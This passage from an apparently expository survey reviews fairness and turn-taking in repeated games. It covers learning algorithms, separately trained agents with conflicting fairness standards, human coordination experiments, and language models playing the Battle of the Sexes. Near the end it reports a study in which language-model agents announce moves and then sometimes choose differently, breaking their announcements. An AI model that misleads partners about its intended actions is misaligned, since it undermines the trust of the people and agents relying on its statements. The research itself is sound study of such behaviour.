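These learners had two advantages over the agents in the Honey-Jar Game. They judged each change by its effect on the whole repeated game, so the later reward for giving way counted immediately. They also had some knowledge of their partner's payoffs, which they needed to tell whether a change would raise the sum or reduce the difference. McAvoy and colleagues tuned σ separately for most games, usually to the value that earned the fairness-mediated learner the most, but report similar results with σ = 0.25 throughout.

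McAvoy and colleagues then asked which rule would spread in a population where more successful rules become more common. The outcome depends on how long the learners have to adapt before their success is measured. In the donation game, selfish learning takes over if they have fewer than about 20 learning steps. With somewhat more steps, whichever rule is common enough at the start takes over. With more than about 60 steps, fairness-mediated learning spreads from any starting share because selfish learners do badly against each other, even though a selfish learner never earns less than a fairness-mediated partner.

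Given enough time, fairness-mediated learning also took over in the other prisoner's dilemmas and in the stag hunt, where cooperation gives the highest payoff but is risky if the partner defects. But selfish learning could survive in the hero game and in one version of the snowdrift game, where alternation is the best outcome. Selfish learners in these games already reach the largest combined payoff but divide it unequally. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, a population in which half the players get 3 and half get 2 averages 2.5, the same as under alternation. Selection that depends on average payoffs therefore favours the fairer rule only where that rule raises the average, so equality alone gives no advantage.

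### Agents trained to different ideas of fairness

Two learners that both aim for a fair outcome can still fail if they aim for different ones. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, consider companies that train their agents separately and only later let them interact. Their simplest example is a Battle of the Sexes with unequal roles:

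| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Meeting at B gives the largest sum, while meeting at S gives equal payoffs and the higher minimum. Choosing between the two with a shared coin toss gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the Nash product. All three outcomes are Pareto-optimal, and a designer could defend any of them as fair. Stastny and colleagues call a clash between such principles of fairness normative disagreement. If player 1 learns to go to B and player 2 learns to go to S, they never meet and both earn nothing. This outcome still satisfies limit-utility fairness because their long-run average payoffs are equal.

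Stastny and colleagues tested two algorithms known for producing cooperation. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) accounts for how its changes will affect the other agent's next learning step. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat learns a joint plan that maximises a chosen welfare function (a formula that ranks pairs of payoffs) and a way to punish departures from that plan. The agents faced either a partner they had trained with or one from a separate training run.

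In the prisoner's dilemma and in a game of collecting coins, where cooperation can take only one form, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In two games with several defensible outcomes, they did somewhat worse even when they had the same goal, and much worse when their goals differed. One was the game above. In the other, two agents move around a grid with two kinds of coin. They can only collect a cooperation coin together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Each agent can also collect a disagreement coin of its own colour by itself. Their total payoff is largest if they always take the cooperation coin, but a plan that also accounts for inequality lets the disadvantaged agent take a disagreement coin from time to time.

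The next table gives the results for tit-for-tat agents in this second game. A score of 1 means that the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two standards, the largest sum or a version of it that subtracts a penalty for inequality:

| Agent in one role aims for | Other agent aims for largest sum | Other agent aims for less inequality | Other agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
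| Largest sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different goals score 0.12 one way round and 0.92 the other, probably because only one of these pairings leads to punishment. When the disadvantaged agent takes disagreement coins, a partner that wants the largest sum treats this as defection and retaliates. If the goals are swapped, the advantaged agent would tolerate its partner taking disagreement coins, but the disadvantaged agent never does so.

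The entries for "either" show results for the remedy that Stastny and colleagues propose, which gives an agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one and draws again from the list if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions on its list. The failing pair's score rises from 0.12 to 0.69 if one agent becomes flexible in this way, and to 0.91 if the other does. In the simpler game, coordination failed only when the two lists shared no welfare function.

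But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If its partner accepts only one outcome, the flexible agent ends up accepting it too, which gives designers a reason to keep their own lists short. Stastny and colleagues show that some of this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose each of two plans is an equilibrium, and player 1 follows the first while player 2 follows the second. Player 1 cannot earn more than the second plan would have given it, or it would gain by departing from that plan. The same holds for player 2 and the first plan. In the game above, if player 1 insists on B and player 2 on S, player 1 can get at most 2 and player 2 at most 1. So neither does better by insisting than by giving way, and agents that do better than this against every partner can be exploited.

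The designers could avoid the clash by agreeing on a welfare function before they train their agents. Clifton and Riché had already proposed this in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft. They treat the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a game between designers, as Brafman and Tennenholtz did, and define each designer's payoff as the limit of the agent's average reward. Agreeing on a welfare function largely settles which equilibrium the agents should aim for, even if nobody yet knows the agents' environment, though several outcomes may still be equally good by the agreed standard.

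In Clifton and Riché's construction, the agents divide time into blocks. At the start of each block, they improve their estimate of the plan that maximises the welfare function and then follow it. If one agent departs from the procedure, the other punishes it for the next block and then returns to cooperation. The learning phases take up a shrinking share of the total time, so the payoffs lost during them disappear from the long-run average, as do those lost during a hazing period. Clifton and Riché prove that neither designer gains by submitting a different algorithm under several conditions, including that each agent can verify whether the other is following the procedure and that punishment leaves a player worse off than cooperation.

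They leave the choice of welfare function to the people who deploy the agents, because they consider it an ethical judgement. Their own experiments used the sum of payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma and a coin game. Both games are symmetric, so the experiments did not involve a conflict between a larger sum and equal averages.

### Adding fairness to the reward

Designers can add a penalty for inequality to each agent's own reward instead of agreeing on a welfare function. The effect depends on what the penalty measures. Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Markov Games*, do this in the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 3 and 2. Their penalty is the squared difference between how often the players meet at one event and how often they meet at the other, so it is zero if they meet at both equally often. The players could base their choices on what happened in the previous round, which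 is enough for them to alternate between the events.

In all ten trials, the players ended up choosing their own favourite 60% of the time, regardless of the previous round. This is the random equilibrium of the stage game, in which attendance is equal but each player earns only 1.2 per round. Alternation would meet the same standard almost exactly and give each player about 2.5 per round. The penalty gives the players no reason beyond the payoffs to prefer alternation, and the algorithm searched for any equilibrium rather than the best one.

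Other designers penalise differences in payoffs, an approach known as inequity aversion. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, find that this can encourage defection when the agents' payoffs differ from the outset. In one of their examples, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but player 2 always gets five extra years because of a previous conviction:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
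| **C** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **D** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

The players' sentences differ by five years if both cooperate, but by only two if player 2 defects while player 1 cooperates. Suppose each player subtracts from their payoff a penalty equal to this difference multiplied by a weight w. Player 2's gain from defecting against a cooperator then rises from 1 to 1 + 3w. Once w is above 1/3, cooperation is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so the only equilibrium of the stage game is for player 1 to cooperate and player 2 to defect. The sentences are more equal than under mutual cooperation, but their total rises from seven years to eight.

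Demir and colleagues instead rescale each agent's rewards to run from 0 to 1. Mutual cooperation then gives both players 0.67, and defecting against a cooperator creates the largest possible difference between their rewards. In a game that the agents have to learn, each agent's scale runs from the lowest to the highest reward level it has experienced so far, so the standard of comparison shifts during play.

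The experiments used Harvest, a game in which ten agents collect apples that grow back only if enough remain nearby. Five agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the penalty for earning less than others was so large that the low earners stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. Under a second method that also rewards equality, the low earners used a beam that temporarily removes other agents from the game, and aimed it mainly at the high earners. The modified versions of both methods largely removed these problems and increased cooperation, but they also changed how agents learn about each other's rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rescaling.

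## Experiments with people and with language models

People often start taking turns in a repeated game without being told to. How often they manage it depends on what they can see of each other's choices and on whether equal turns bring equal payoffs.

### Two coffee shops

Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, studied a game they call the Battle of the Exes. Two former partners take their coffee breaks at the same time in a town with two coffee shops, one better than the other. If they go to different shops, one gets the better coffee and the other the worse. If they choose the same shop, neither gets anything out of the break. As in the Battle of the Sexes, the players can share the gains equally by taking turns, but here they have to avoid each other instead of meeting.

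The experiment took place online with 568 people in 284 pairs. Each player steered a marker towards one of two targets. One target paid 1 cent, and the other paid 2 cents in the low-stakes version or 4 cents in the high-stakes version. The computer randomly chose which target paid more in each round. Pairs played 60 rounds at low stakes or 50 at high stakes. Some pairs chose their targets in secret and could not change course afterwards. Others saw each other move and could turn around at any time.

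The next table covers the 223 pairs in the main comparisons. The fairness ratio is the number of rounds in which the less successful player got the larger payoff, divided by the same number for the other player:

| Condition | Pairs | Rounds without a tie | Average fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret choice, low stakes | 52 | about 70% | 0.62 |
| Secret choice, high stakes | 56 | about 70% | 0.51 |
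| Visible movement, low stakes | 46 | 84% | 0.69 |
| Visible movement, high stakes | 69 | 84% | 0.69 |

Seeing the partner move roughly halved the number of ties. It also made the division more equal at high stakes, but at low stakes the difference was too small to rule out chance. Even the players who chose in secret did much better than the random equilibrium of the stage game, in which they would have tied in 56% of rounds at low stakes and 68% at high stakes.

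The average fairness ratios in the table are all below the roughly 0.74 that two players would average if each tossed a separate coin for 50 rounds. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that studies of this game do not consistently report such a baseline. The ratios tended to form two clusters, so the averages combine pairs that shared almost equally with pairs in which one player usually got the better target. The averages don't show how many pairs alternated, and Hawkins and Goldstone put the breakdown by type of convention in a supplement.

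Players could also be fair without alternating. If one player always goes to the top target and the other always to the bottom one, they never tie, and their average payoffs even out in the long run because the larger payoff is placed at random. This convention was more common among pairs who chose in secret.

Some pairs did not need a convention to play fairly. Hawkins and Goldstone measured how predictable each round was from the ones before it. Among pairs who could see each other move, play was much more predictable at high stakes than at low stakes, although the two groups were equally fair and had equally few ties. At low stakes, players could settle each round as it came, with one turning away in time. At high stakes, they initially held out longer for the better target, but about a third of the way through they had less conflict than the low-stakes pairs. The same average payoffs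 can therefore come from a stable rule or from improvised concessions.

Only some pairs shared equally when players could see each other's movements. In *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies in a transparent decision game*, Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues (2023) seated people face to face at a transparent touchscreen. If both touched the same colour, the player who preferred it got 4 units and the other got 3. If each touched their own favourite, both got 2. The players received no explicit instructions about the task. Of 19 pairs, 10 took turns, 5 settled on one player's favourite, and 4 failed to coordinate. Afterwards, 14 of the 20 turn-takers could explain the payoffs, but only 1 of the other 18 players could. Some unequal outcomes may therefore reflect confusion about the game more than indifference to fairness.

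Three pairs reached the maximum average of 3.5 units per player, two of them with a fixed choice and one by taking turns.

Macaques playing the same game for liquid rewards also learned to coordinate. Five of nine pairs settled on one animal's preferred colour. The other four settled on one side of the screen, and since the colours changed sides at random, each animal got its preferred colour about half the time. These four pairs came close to equal long-run averages, but they could have done so without caring about equality or keeping track of whose turn it was.

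### When equal turns bring unequal payoffs

In symmetric games, people can get equal payoffs by simply taking turns. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, cite an experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues in which people took turns in more than 80% of repeated Battle of the Sexes games. Romero and Zhang studied what happens when equal turns no longer bring equal payoffs.

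In their version, meeting at player 2's favourite outcome pays that player 10 and player 1 nothing. Meeting at player 1's favourite pays player 1 10θ and player 2 nothing, where θ is a whole number from 1 to 5. If the players fail to coordinate, each loses 1. With θ = 1 the game is symmetric, and alternation gives 5 each. With larger values, three reasonable principles recommend different patterns. The table gives the average payoffs for θ = 2, and the last column gives the share of all 288 matches with θ above 1 that settled on each pattern:

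| Pattern | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs: player 1's favourite once, then player 2's θ times | 6.67 | 6.67 | 13.33 | 18% |
| Equal turns | 10 | 5 | 15 | 23% |
| Largest sum: always player 1's favourite | 20 | 0 | 20 | 5% |
| Always player 2's favourite | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5% |
| Anything else | – | – | – | 49% |

The 144 participants played for real money, in matches of 67 to 142 rounds. Only the first pattern is both limit-utility fair and Pareto optimal, and fewer than one match in five reached it. It is also the hardest to carry out because the players have to count turns. With θ = 5, player 1 gets one good turn and then must give way five times in a row. Very few pairs maximised the total payoff, and no participant mentioned it as a goal in the survey afterwards.

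The disagreement made turn-taking less common. Among pairs with no earlier experience, 58% took turns in some form when the game was symmetric, but only 25% did so at θ = 5. (The paper assigns these figures to a broader category that includes turn-taking and gives higher ones for turn-taking alone. A category can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the paper must have swapped the labels.) Players also tended to prefer the principle that suited their role. Those in player 1's position more often offered equal turns, while those in player 2's position held out for equal payoffs.

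In one match at θ = 2, neither player gave way, and both averaged 4.5. Without the conflict, both would have done better under either rule, averaging 6.67 each with equal payoffs, or 10 and 5 with equal turns. The trained agents of Stastny and colleagues failed in much the same way when their designers had different ideas of fairness.

The games people had already played influenced which rule they chose. Groups that moved from the symmetric game to less equal ones often kept taking equal turns (34% of the unequal matches, compared with 14% for equal payoffs). In groups that started at θ = 5, equal payoffs (22%) were more common than equal turns (12%). The same people, facing the same payoffs, might therefore have chosen a different rule if they had played the games in another order.

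### Refusing to cooperate with an extortioner

People's motives are easier to infer from a choice between a fairer division and more money for themselves than from turn-taking. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer program. Some faced an extortionate program, which kept its own gains larger than theirs. Others faced a generous program, which bore most of the loss whenever the two fell short of full cooperation. A person earned the most against either program by cooperating in every round. Doing so also equalised the payoffs against the generous program, but led to the greatest inequality against the extortionate one.

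In the first three rounds, people cooperated about 31% of the time. By the last three rounds, cooperation had risen to 85% against the generous program but was still 33% against the extortionate one. Purely selfish learners should have learned to cooperate in both cases. In simulations by McAvoy and colleagues, a learner that also values fairness reproduced the difference. The difference was smaller with milder versions of the two programs, where fairness and self-interest conflicted less.

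The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing against a computer. They seem to object to another person profiting at their expense, not to unequal payoffs as such. If so, people may demand less equality from a partner they know is an artificial agent than from a person.

### GPT-4 and a partner that takes turns

Large language models learn to predict what comes next from vast amounts of text, which presumably includes descriptions of turn-taking. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five of these models would take turns: GPT-4, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the results describe an early generation.

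Akata and colleagues described the Battle of the Sexes to the models in words. If both players chose the same option, the one who preferred it received 10 and the other received 7. Otherwise, both received nothing. The models played ten rounds and saw the full history before each choice. One of their opponents was a program that alternated between the two options, beginning with the one the model preferred. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in all ten rounds, so the two players chose the same option only half the time. Changing the labels, the cover story or the payoffs did not make GPT-4 alternate.

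GPT-4 could nevertheless recognise the pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move, its predictions were correct from the fifth round on. When it only watched the game, they were correct from the third round on. Akata and colleagues then had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before each of its own and reason from that prediction, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this prompt, GPT-4 began to alternate in the fifth round.

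The paper concentrates on how often the players met, but it also reports how often player 1 chose its favourite. In some pairings, this is enough to calculate both averages:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Rounds in which they met | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Alternating program | 50% | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Prompted GPT-4 | Alternating program | 80% | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted GPT-4 | 100% | 10 | 7 |
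| Prompted GPT-4 | Prompted GPT-4 | 100% | 10 | 7 |

Perfect alternation would have given both players 8.5. The prompt brought GPT-4 closer to this when its partner was already taking turns. But when two prompted copies played each other, both chose player 1's favourite option in every round. Their coordination rate was perfect, but player 2 earned 30% less than player 1. A model that predicts that its partner will insist on its own favourite does best by giving in, so better predictions can lead to a stable but unequal outcome.

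The same method also improved play with people. In an experiment, 195 participants played ten rounds of each game against GPT-4, after being told that their opponent might be human. Those who faced the prompted version in the Battle of the Sexes coordinated more often, earned more, and were more likely to think that their opponent was a person. Akata and colleagues report the participants' scores and the coordination rate, but these figures are not enough to tell whether the players' average payoffs were equal.

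### Newer models and other measures

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) later used the human choices from this experiment to test how well language models predict people. It compared 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model, trained only to continue text, and an aligned version, trained further towards responses that people approve of. For every decision, it compared the probability that a model assigned to each option with the person's choice.

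In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, the base model predicted people better in 81 pairs and the aligned model in 13. Across all the repeated games, which also included bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, the count was 213 to 22. But the aligned models predicted people better in one-round games and in the first round of repeated games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment moves predictions towards what people should do in theory, while behaviour in longer games depends more on retaliation, reciprocity and what has happened so far.

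This matters for studies of turn-taking that use aligned models as stand-ins for people, because turn-taking depends on the history of play. However, the count of 81 to 13 combines two games, so it does not show whether aligned models predict too much alternation or too little. Predicting people is also a different task from playing well, so a model could predict people's choices poorly and still be a fair partner.

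Letting models exchange messages does not reliably help them coordinate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had copies of GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play the Battle of the Sexes in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. In some games, each agent sent a message before every round. Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o went from almost never coordinating to coordinating moderately often. With messages, it improved only slightly. Llama 4 Maverick did as well or better with messages in Vietnamese, but often slightly worse in English and Arabic. Each configuration ran only ten times and the results varied widely, so the differences between languages are tentative.

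Buscemi and colleagues report only the two agents' combined rewards and how often they coordinated. Ten meetings give a combined 170 points whether the agents finish with 85 each or with 100 and 70, so these results also cannot show whether the agents' average payoffs were equal.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, compare payoffs between agents, but in groups of five and in other games. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In every round, each agent planned in private, announced a move and then chose one, which could differ from its announcement. In one game, the agents order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill. Five copies of GPT-5.2 always chose the expensive meal and earned 2.00 each. Five copies of Llama 4 Maverick almost always chose the cheap meal and earned 2.99 on average, close to the 3.00 each would earn if all five always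 chose it. Payoffs were almost equal within each group, but the Llama agents earned about 50% more than the GPT-5.2 agents.

Payoffs were less equal in mixed groups. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others as empty talk, which created payoff gaps in the first round that lasted through all ten. Results from single-model groups may therefore overstate how fairly agents from different companies would divide payoffs. The study measures broken promises, trust and payoff gaps, so it leaves open whether these newer models would take turns in a Battle of the Sexes.

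### From ten rounds to the limit

A finite experiment can show that players have settled into a pattern, which determines their long-run averages if it continues, but it cannot prove that those averages are equal, because later play could change them. When prompted GPT-4 played the alternating program, it chose its favourite option in each of the first four rounds and gained a lead of 6 points. From the fifth round on, the two alternated and earned the same on average. Their ten-round averages of 7.1 and 6.5 therefore understate how fair the pattern is, since both would approach 8.5 if it continued. Unprompted GPT-4 would keep its advantage of 1.5 points per round for as long as it kept choosing its favourite.

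Ten rounds can reveal a regular pattern such as alternation. If a fair coin decided who got the better payoff each round, perfect alternation would occur in only 1 of 512 ten-round games. Irregular patterns take many more rounds to judge. Suppose one player gets the better payoff in 55% of rounds, in no particular order. After 100 rounds, this is hard to distinguish from an even split, because chance often produces a 55 to 45 division. The difference reaches two standard errors only after about 400 rounds.

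Conversely, a convention that is fair in the limit can look unfair in a short game. In Hawkins and Goldstone's high-stakes game, two players who always went to their own target would each earn an average of 125 cents over 50 rounds, but their totals would differ by about 17 cents on average. Over 5,000 rounds, the expected gap would grow to about 168 cents, while the gap per round would fall from 0.34 cents to 0.03.

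Players in short games may also change their behaviour if they know when the game will end. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, found that language models in ten-round dilemmas defected more as the known last round approached. Hawkins and Goldstone saw conflict increase again in the final rounds at low stakes. Romero and Zhang avoided a known ending by telling participants that each round would be followed by another with probability 0.99, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.99. Their experiment is the closest of these to the theory's assumption of patient players.

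All of these experiments kept partners together for the whole game. They therefore provide no evidence on whether people or language models would accept a hazing period that lowers their payoffs, or whether a player who has just had a good turn would switch to a new partner before the old one gets a good turn too.
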